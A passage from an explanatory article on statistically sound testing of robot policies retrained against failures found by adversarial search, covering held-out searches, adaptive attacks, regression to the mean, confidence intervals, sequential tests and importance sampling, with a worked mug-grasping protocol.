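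To detect such behaviour, engineers can score the same rollouts with a stricter check or watch recordings of them. When Song and colleagues corrected the checks, up to 9.1% of a policy's results changed, though they did not study repaired policies. A repair would appear false if the stricter check rejected many more of the repaired policy's successes than of the original's.

Finally, the policy may have got worse in ordinary conditions, which the search doesn't test. It may have become more cautious, like the driving model that braked on empty streets. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that constant attacks encourage such caution, so they train their adversary to attack only at critical moments. Testing and timing the old and retrained policies in ordinary conditions would show whether the retrained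 one is worse. In *Adversarial Policies*, a policy retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal opponent. Mixing normal opponents into the training reduced the damage, but the normal opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48%. KataGo also got weaker over its nine rounds of retraining, and the version from before the first round beat the final one in 66% of games.

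## What to hold out when searching again

The final test can miss a false repair if it overlaps with the training data, for example by using the same mugs, the same search or the same kind of change. Engineers can remove these overlaps one at a time.

### How far apart training and test can be

The levels below run roughly from weakest to strongest, for a policy retrained on thick handles:

| What the test changes | Mug example | What a good result supports |
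|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The same mug, in slightly different starting positions | The policy handles the found cases |
| Scenes and objects | Other mugs with equally thick handles, on other tables | It handles the same weakness outside the training scenes |
| Failures from the same search | Handles that the search found but engineers kept out of training | It handles what this search tends to find |
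| Search algorithm | Handles that a different search finds in the repaired policy | A new search finds fewer failures of this type |
| Perturbation type | Ordinary mugs, with the camera moved | A new search finds fewer failures of another type too |

New seeds, new scenes and stored failures all test whether the policy handles the found cases, with each test defining those cases more broadly than the last. Engineers have to run a new search to show that it would find fewer failures. None of these tests, including the new search, shows that the robot will fail less often in use, since that depends on how common each condition is.

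The final test should change several things at once. Using a different search algorithm with the same training mug and table changes only the algorithm. The weaker levels are still useful for diagnosis. If the policy passes with new seeds but fails on new tables, it has probably learned a grasp that depends on the training scene. Practice with thick handles was unlikely to help with a moved camera, so a poor result there doesn't mean that the repair failed.

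Many searches create new candidates by altering earlier failures, so a random split may put a failure in the training set and a near-copy of it in the test set. Engineers should keep each failure and everything derived from it on the same side of the split, or hold out a whole run of the search. Zhao and colleagues ran each search three times, so they could have trained on scenes from one run and tested on scenes from another without any extra searching.

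### Searching the repaired policy afresh

Stored failures are easy to rerun, and a policy that still fails on them clearly needs more work. A good score on them is much less informative, because the old policy's failures can't include weaknesses that retraining created or that the first search missed.

The next failure can also be of a different kind. In *Adversarial Policies*, the first opponents seemed to win by moving in ways that confused the simulated robot, since this stopped working when the robot couldn't observe their position. After the robot was retrained, a new opponent won by physically getting in its way. Replaying the first opponents' games would not have revealed this new failure.

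The search therefore has to run again on the repaired policy and adapt to what it does. A failure-predicting classifier, like the one Kanwal and colleagues use to guide their search, needs retraining on the repaired policy's results, or it will keep selecting scenes where the old policy failed. Zhao and colleagues sort scenes using a map of the VLA's internal activations, which retraining changes, so the map needs rebuilding too. This takes little computation, since they built the original by running the policy for a single step in 32 scenes per task. Some runs of the new search can start from old failures, as long as others start elsewhere.

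### What image-classifier defences taught

Researchers who defend image classifiers learned over several years the value of adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for the defence being tested. An attack makes small changes to an image until the classifier mislabels it. In 2017, hardly anyone tested a new defence adaptively. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and circumvented seven.

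One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. When its designers attacked it using a small set of fixed resizings, the classifier was still 32.8% accurate, but their attack had overfitted to that set. An attack optimized over the whole range of random resizings reduced the accuracy to zero.

The 2018 paper defines an adaptive attack as one that researchers build after the defence is complete, using what they know about it. If the defence changes, they need a new attack. The paper compares running a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

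By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using existing techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already warned against this, because an attack developed against earlier defences can fail on a new one that is no more robust.

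Tramèr and colleagues began by reading the paper and code for each of thirteen defences to work out where the defence might break. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That conclusion now looks too strong, because *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On ten of the 24 defended models tested, the program found 3.0 to 50.8% more adversarial images than a strong fixed set of attacks. On the rest, its attacks were about as strong or stronger.

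For a robot, engineers can get similar clues by watching the repaired policy. If it now grips every mug by the rim, they should include full and upside-down mugs in the search.

The high share of broken defences doesn't carry over directly to robots. An image attack can change every pixel and often has access to the model's gradients, whereas most robot searches use only the results of rollouts. But with robots too, a test designed before the repair may miss whatever the repair changed.

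*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also argues against limiting an attacker's computing time. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Using the same search budget for the old and repaired policies makes the comparison fair. But if the search finds no failures in the repaired policy, engineers should run it once more with a much larger budget to see whether the failures are gone or only harder to find.

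### Choosing a second search

A second search can differ from the first in its optimizer, its objective or its parameterization, which is the way it describes a scene.

The optimizer chooses which conditions to try next. A search that copies the worst handles and alters them slightly may stay close to the first failures it finds. Another search could sample handles more widely and use a classifier to pick likely failures. Changing the optimizer can also expose gradient masking. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), if an attack that needs no gradients sometimes succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, the defence has probably removed some failures and only hidden others.

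The objective is what the search tries to maximize, such as the failure rate or how far a mug slips in the gripper. Tramèr and colleagues warn that many objectives are poor proxies for success, so even a perfect optimizer would miss real failures. A search for slipping might return cases where the mug slides two centimetres but still reaches the shelf, so engineers should confirm the results with the task's own success check.

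The parameterization limits which failures a search can find. A search that varies only a handle's thickness, height and angle can't produce a kink or a sharp edge, whichever optimizer it uses. Moving points on the handle's surface, as Goel and colleagues do with other objects, can produce both. For instructions, a second search could vary who is speaking, such as a child or someone in a hurry, instead of using the eight styles that Srikanth and colleagues use.

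If engineers can change only one of these, the parameterization is usually the best choice because changing it can let the search find entirely new failures. A smaller change can still be informative. Zhao and colleagues compared two adaptive searches that differed mainly in whether the objective rewarded variety. π₀.₅ improved greatly on scenes from the search that rewarded variety, but barely improved on scenes from the other.

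Engineers should run both searches on the policy before repairing it. If the second search finds few failures in the unrepaired policy, it is too weak to show that the repaired policy is robust. If nearly all the failures it finds closely resemble those from the first search, it adds little as an independent test.

### Searches that keep finding the same failure

An adversary rewarded for each failure can earn as much by repeating one failure as by finding new ones. According to *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, adversaries trained by reinforcement learning often converge on a few trivial or repetitive patterns, a problem called mode collapse. For example, an adversary that rewrites commands might find one adverb that makes the robot fail and add it to every command. Training on those commands would teach the policy little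 beyond how to handle that adverb. A final test with the same adversary could produce hundreds of failures with one cause and miss every other weakness.

Other kinds of search can also narrow. Zhao and colleagues use CMA-ES, an optimizer that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over scene settings. It draws eight scenes at a time and shifts the distribution towards those that score highest. When the score was the failure rate alone, its scenes clustered around a few configurations. Kanwal and colleagues had a similar problem when a single decision tree guided the search. On GR00T-N1.6, one such search covered 78.1% of the possible object positions, compared with about 86% for the other five methods. Guiding the search with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, avoided the drop in coverage and found more varied failures.

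Zhao and colleagues counter the clustering by lowering the reward for repeated finds. Each cell of their map has a threshold t, which starts at 0. A scene with failure rate P gets a reward of P − t. If P is higher than t, t then moves a tenth of the way towards P. If every scene found in a cell has a 75% failure rate, the first gets 0.75 and the eleventh gets only 0.26, less than the 0.5 for a scene with a 50% failure rate in an empty cell. When no new scene gets a positive reward, the search restarts from the worst scene in a randomly chosen cell.

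This variety has limits. The map reduces the VLA's activations to two numbers, which capture about half of the variation between scenes. The map also uses only activations from the start of a rollout, so two scenes that produce similar activations at first but lead to different mistakes later can end up in the same cell.

Reinforcement learning can avoid collapse if the reward includes variety. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) used such a reward to find weaknesses in vision-language models. The search covered 126 skills and had the highest average failure rate per skill of the methods compared, at 48.27%. These models do not control robots, but rewarding variety could also work in a search over instructions.

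To detect a collapse, engineers can run several short searches from different starting points and group the failures by cause. If every run ends with the same failure, they can exclude that failure and search again.

### How a held-out test wears out

A good test loses its value if engineers consult it after every round. Suppose they train 20 versions of the mug policy, each with a true success rate of 80% on the held-out handles, and test each with 100 rollouts. The best version will score about 87% by luck alone. The held-out handles influenced which version the engineers chose, even though they supplied no training data.

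Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them into training and holdout halves. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout half, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

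Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout data. If a result is about the same on both halves, the analyst receives only the training result. If the results differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

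The formal guarantee needs far more data than robot tests can provide. By the paper's formula, answering ten questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, while allowing for one case of overfitting, would take about a million samples. The samples must also be drawn independently from one distribution, and an adaptive search doesn't draw them that way. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their own experiment.

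Another of their arguments is more practical for robots because it limits how much engineers can learn from each test and requires no assumption about how the data arose. If the only possible answers are pass and fail, four tests can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 sequences of answers. Suppose an untouched test passes a bad policy 1% of the time. After four answers, the chance that it wrongly passes the next policy is at most 16%. If the engineers stop at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been a fail, so the chance that a bad policy passes in any of five attempts is at most 5%. A detailed score for every handle would give the engineers much more information and let them overfit much faster.

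*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes using one dataset to form hypotheses and another to confirm them before publication. Luo and colleagues split their driving scenes in a similar way. When repairing a policy, engineers can run a development search after every round to help choose data and decide when to stop, then run a separate, sealed search only after freezing the policy. It's better to seal the search program than a list of conditions, because a list can't adapt to the repaired policy.

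Someone outside the team can keep the sealed search. The engineers give the keeper the frozen policy and a description of the repair, so that the keeper can adapt the search to the repair. They get back only a pass or a fail. If the policy fails, the engineers will need to see some of the failures to fix them. From then on, that search can be used only for development, and the keeper has to prepare another. This arrangement causes delays and makes it harder for the engineers to notice the keeper's mistakes, such as impossible mugs or a faulty success check.

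### A protocol for picking up mugs

Suppose a team wants to repair a policy that picks up mugs by the handle. Before retraining, they set up four searches in simulation:

- *Training search:* varies the handle's thickness, height and angle by altering the worst handles found so far. Its failures supply the training data.
- *Development search:* varies the same three numbers on other mugs and tables, guided by a random forest. The team sees its results after every round.
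- *Sealed handle search:* moves points on the handle's surface and looks for mugs that slip as far as possible. It uses mugs and tables that appear nowhere else.
- *Sealed camera search:* uses ordinary mugs and varies the position and direction of the camera, which stay fixed in all the training data.

A colleague who takes no part in the retraining keeps the two sealed searches. The team and this colleague agree in advance what counts as a pass, for example at most half as many confirmed failures as the original policy had and no serious drop in performance on everyday mugs. To measure that drop, the team draws a new random sample of mugs from the target kitchens for each test. New samples stay useful longer than a fixed set, and they indicate how often the robot will fail in use.

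With four rollouts per condition in every search, the work could look like this:

| Stage | What runs | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Training search on the original policy | 2,000 |
| | Development search (800) and everyday mugs (400) | 1,200 |
| After the first retraining | Development search and everyday mugs | 1,200 |
| | New training search on the repaired policy | 2,000 |
| After the second retraining | Development search and everyday mugs | 1,200 |
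| Final test | Sealed handle search on the original and final policies | 1,600 |
| | Sealed camera search on the original and final policies | 1,600 |
| | Repeated tests of failures from the sealed searches | 2,400 |

For the repeated tests, the keeper takes the 20 worst conditions from each sealed search and runs the policy that failed in them 20 more times in each. This removes conditions in which the policy failed only by chance. The keeper also runs the original policy in the conditions where the final policy failed, to find out which failures are new.

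### What to drop first

The protocol takes 13,200 rollouts for one task. Goel and colleagues used about as many simulated insertions in a single search, which took a few hours at most. A large VLA would be much slower. If each rollout took 30 seconds of computing, the protocol would take 110 hours on one GPU, or 11 hours on ten. Running that many rollouts on a physical robot would be impractical, so the team would search in simulation and test only a few of the confirmed failures on the real arm.

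If the budget is too small, the team should drop the sealed camera search first. This saves 2,800 rollouts, including the repeated tests, but the team can then make no claim about moved cameras. If that isn't enough, the team can save another 1,200 rollouts by running the development search only on the original policy and retesting 50 of its failures after each retraining. The stored failures will go out of date, but the team uses them only for guidance, not for the final verdict.

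That leaves 9,200 rollouts, of which 4,000 belong to the training searches. The team can reduce the rest further by running each condition once during a search and repeating only those that fail, though this will miss some handles that cause only occasional failures. They should keep the sealed handle search on both policies, because without the run on the original policy they couldn't tell whether a low number of failures came from the repair or from a weak search.

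## Measuring the result of a repeated search

Suppose a search tries 1,000 mug handles ten times each, and the policy's true success rate is 80% on each handle. By chance, about six handles will produce four successes or fewer. A search for low scores will select those six, with an average measured success rate of about 39%. If the engineers test the same handles again, the rate will rise to about 80% without any training. If they had retrained the policy between the two tests, they could easily have credited the retraining with a gain of 41 points.

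The old policy may fail less often when it is rerun on the failures a search found, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Engineers should therefore rerun the old policy on those failures, with new random seeds, before they claim any gain from retraining.

### Retesting the old policy

A real search returns a mixture of bad luck and real weaknesses. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time on 480 handles and 20% of the time on another 20. The search runs each handle four times and returns those with at most one success. On average, it will return about 16 of the difficult handles and 13 of the others:

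| Test on the 29 returned handles | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Old policy, during the search | 17% |
| Old policy, retested | 47% |
| Repaired policy | 85% |

The gain is 38 points, not 68.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured the same effect in a benchmark that runs AI agents with and without added "skills". The average loss was 56.2 points in the cases selected because a skill seemed to make the agent worse, but only 9.9 points in trials held back from the selection, so most of the apparent loss was noise and some of it was real.

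Searches that keep the most extreme result in each cell of a map, as Zhao and colleagues do, are especially prone to this problem. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that such searches can end with a collection of mostly lucky results, which in an adversarial search are conditions where the policy was unlucky. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) therefore reruns every stored result many times and rebuilds the map from the averages.

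The effect appears in Zhao and colleagues' results. They kept only scenes in which one to three of the four rollouts had succeeded, so average success on them during the search was at most 75%. When they ran the original π₀.₅ again on the scenes held out from random sampling, it succeeded 77.4% of the time. They compared the retrained policies with these new runs, so bad luck during the search did not inflate the measured gains.

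The retest needs new seeds because a simulator that repeats exactly will also repeat the unlucky rollout. Many simulators don't repeat exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a simulated mobile robot that can produce different outcomes from identical inputs, partly because timing and communication delays vary. Engineers can run the old policy's retest twice to find out how much results vary when nothing has changed. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well learned simulators reproduce robot failures, does this with 50 extra rollouts for each combination of task and policy.

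Failures caused by faulty simulated physics can recur in every retest, so retesting doesn't filter them out. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators.

### Equal budgets

If each rollout has a probability h of hitting a failing region, a search will miss that region in n independent rollouts with probability

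(1 − h)ⁿ

For h = 0.001, the chance of missing the weakness is about 37% with n = 1,000 rollouts and less than 1% with 5,000. If engineers used 5,000 rollouts on the old policy and 1,000 on the repaired one, the weakness would seem to disappear more than a third of the time, even if retraining had changed nothing. An adaptive search doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it also finds more failures with a larger budget.

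Both searches should also run each condition the same number of times. With 3,200 rollouts, a search can try 800 conditions four times each or 3,200 conditions once. If the second search starts from stored failures or a trained classifier, the rollouts that produced them count towards its budget.

Even with equal budgets, a single total can mislead. It is better to plot the number of failures found against the number of rollouts used, for both policies, and to do the same for random search. With invented numbers, the curves might contain these points:

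| Search | Policy | Failures after 500 rollouts | Failures after 2,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Old | 150 | 800 |
| Adversarial | Repaired | 6 | 400 |
| Random | Old | 50 | 200 |
| Random | Repaired | 40 | 160 |

After 500 rollouts of adversarial search, the repair appears to have removed 96% of failures. After 2,000, the figure is 50%, because the search needed longer to find the remaining weaknesses. Random search shows only a 20% drop in failures, which is the best estimate of the change over the whole range of conditions. Random search also provides a baseline for checking whether the adversarial search still works on the repaired policy. Here the adversarial search did worse than random search at first, so stopping after 500 rollouts would have been a mistake.

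Kanwal and colleagues plot such curves for four VLAs and show the variation over ten runs. On three of the models, the guided searches began to outperform random selection within the first 50 scenes. Zhao and colleagues plot the number of usable scenes against rollouts, with three runs per method. Both groups compare search methods on unrepaired policies, but the same kind of plot also works for comparing policies.

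The curves should count distinct failures where possible. On GR00T-N1.6, Kanwal and colleagues' best search nearly doubled the share of failing scenes compared with random selection, but the share of object positions with at least one failure rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. The search mostly found more failures at positions where random selection had also found some.

### When a search finds no failures

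A policy with failure rate p gets through n independent rollouts without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 rollouts without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For 99% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.6/n.

This rule of three is common in medicine. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, because finding none doesn't prove that a drug is safe.

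The rule of three requires independent samples from a stated distribution, such as mugs drawn at random from the target kitchens. A search chooses its conditions using earlier results, so 1,000 rollouts without a failure do not show that the failure rate in those kitchens is below 0.3%. For example, the search may have varied only the mug handles and missed failures in dim light.

Passing 1,000 adversarial tests is stronger evidence than passing 1,000 random ones if the adversarial tests are harder, but a search often needs failures to identify which tests are hard. Kanwal and colleagues' classifier, for instance, begins training only after the search has produced both a success and a failure. Against a policy that never fails, their search would keep choosing scenes by how much they differ from earlier ones, a method that found hardly more failures than random selection.

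Independence can also fail in an ordinary random test. Suppose a robot picks up ten randomly chosen mugs 30 times each and never fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, which here is only ten despite the 300 rollouts. Up to about 26% of all mugs could still be ones the robot always drops. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the paper recommends treating a whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between its jobs.

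### Intervals for typical robot trials

A success rate from a few dozen trials is a rough estimate. The usual textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly near 0 and 100%, and it has zero width for 20 successes in 20 trials. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval in such cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 successes in 20 trials includes true success rates as low as 83.2%.

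The Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives these ranges:

| Trials | Observed success of 50% | Observed success of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 60–98% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 70–97% |
| 40 | 35–65% | 77–96% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 87–93% |

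Goel and colleagues' repaired policy inserted a printed plug in 36 of 40 physical trials, which gives an interval of 77 to 96%. The old policy succeeded in 9 of 40, or 12 to 38%, so the repaired policy is almost certainly better at inserting that plug. Most differences are smaller and take more trials to detect. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes for any claim about a single task.

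These intervals cover only the luck of the trials. They don't include the variation between training runs, which can be larger.

### Running both policies on the same conditions

Engineers can often detect a smaller difference by running both policies in the same conditions and comparing the results one by one. The comparison uses only the conditions in which one policy succeeds and the other fails, because the others don't help to tell the policies apart.

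Suppose the old policy succeeds in 60 of 100 conditions and the repaired one succeeds in 70 of the same 100. If the policies were equally good, results from two separate samples would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. But suppose the repaired policy succeeded in 14 conditions where the old one failed, and failed in four where the old one succeeded. If neither policy were better, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Engineers can also examine the four new failures to see where the repair may have done harm.

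Pairing helps less if the results in each condition are mostly luck. A split of 25 gains and 15 losses would give the same totals but would occur about 15% of the time by chance.

During a day of tests on a physical robot, lighting and camera position can drift. Zhao and colleagues alternated between the two policies they were comparing so that such changes would affect both.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

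Checking the result after every few trials and stopping once the difference is significant makes a false positive more likely. With an ordinary 5% test applied at ten evenly spaced points, this procedure wrongly finds a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time. Adding more trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem.

Sequential tests let engineers check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. Engineers first choose the largest acceptable risk of a false result and the maximum number of trials. STEP spreads that risk over the trials and calculates in advance which combinations of successes are clear enough to justify stopping. After each pair of trials, the engineers look up whether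 to stop or continue.

In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 physical trials and another in 92%. STEP would have needed 19 trials of each to reach a decision. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, STEP reached no decision. In that case, engineers should report that the evidence doesn't show which policy is better.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

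Xₙ₊₁ = (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)) Xₙ

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a step size between 0 and 1. The test adjusts ξ after each pair, using only the results so far, so that X grows faster when the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineers stop and declare the new policy better if X reaches 20. If ξ stayed at 0.5 and the new policy scored 0.8 and the old one 0.4 every time, X would grow by 20% per pair and pass 20 after 17 pairs.

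On five physical tasks, N-SCORE would have used 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 for a fixed test. On five simulated tasks, it would have used 598, compared with 1,280 and 2,000. But a policy can earn more partial credit without finishing the task more often. In *RoboCoEvo*'s meat-canning task, for example, the retrained policy got much further but still never finished.

Both tests assume independent trials from a fixed distribution. Engineers can therefore use them on random samples of everyday mugs, or on conditions drawn at random from a frozen list of failures, but not on rollouts from a search that is still adapting.

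### Three numbers to report separately

A report on a repair should include the worst case found, the failure rate under a stated distribution, and the nominal success rate. In the mug example, they change by very different amounts:

| | Old policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confirmed success rate | 20% (thick handle) | 25% (handle near the rim) |
| Failure rate if a tenth of mugs have thick handles and the rest are nominal | 12.5% | 7.8% |
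| Nominal success rate | 95% | 93% |

The worst case hardly improved, but the failure rate in this kitchen fell by more than a third. Nominal success dropped slightly. The true worst case may be worse than the one the search found, and a stronger search might find it.

Even researchers who run searches sometimes mix these numbers up. Kanwal and colleagues write in their abstract that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", but the first figure comes from random scenes and the second from scenes their search selected.

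### From search results to a failure rate

Because a search favours difficult conditions, engineers have to weight its rollouts before averaging them into a failure rate for use, a method called importance sampling. If q(θ) is the probability of condition θ in use and s(θ) is the probability that the test procedure chose it, the estimated failure rate over N rollouts is

(1/N) Σ [q(θᵢ)/s(θᵢ)] · failᵢ

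where failᵢ is 1 if rollout i failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of mugs in a kitchen have thick handles, but half of the 2,000 test rollouts use them. The old policy fails in 800 of the 1,000 rollouts with thick handles and 50 of the 1,000 with ordinary ones. The unweighted failure rate is 42.5%. Each rollout with a thick handle has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each with an ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted rate is (800 × 0.02 + 50 × 1.98)/2,000, or 5.75%.

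Weighting is most useful when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 rollouts. Random testing would take about 280,000 rollouts to produce 100 failures.

However, engineers usually can't apply weights to the log of an ordinary search, because they don't know s(θ). Zhao and colleagues draw scenes from a known distribution, but a solver then moves objects in some of them, which changes the probabilities. It is simpler to finish the search, build a fixed distribution that favours the failures it found, and take new samples from that. Some samples should still come from q, or the estimate will miss failures that the search never reached. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes the two distributions in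 this way, which also limits the weights. If a tenth of the samples come from q, no weight can exceed 10.

### What to report

- The success rates of both policies on the found failures, measured with new seeds.
- The perturbation types, the search budget, the number of rollouts per condition and the number of search runs.
- Curves of failures found against rollouts for both policies, with random search as the baseline.
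- The worst confirmed condition for each policy and the number of retests behind it.
- The failure rate under a named distribution, with an interval and the number of independent objects or runs.
- Nominal success for both policies, task by task.
- The number of training runs, and the rule that decided when testing stopped.
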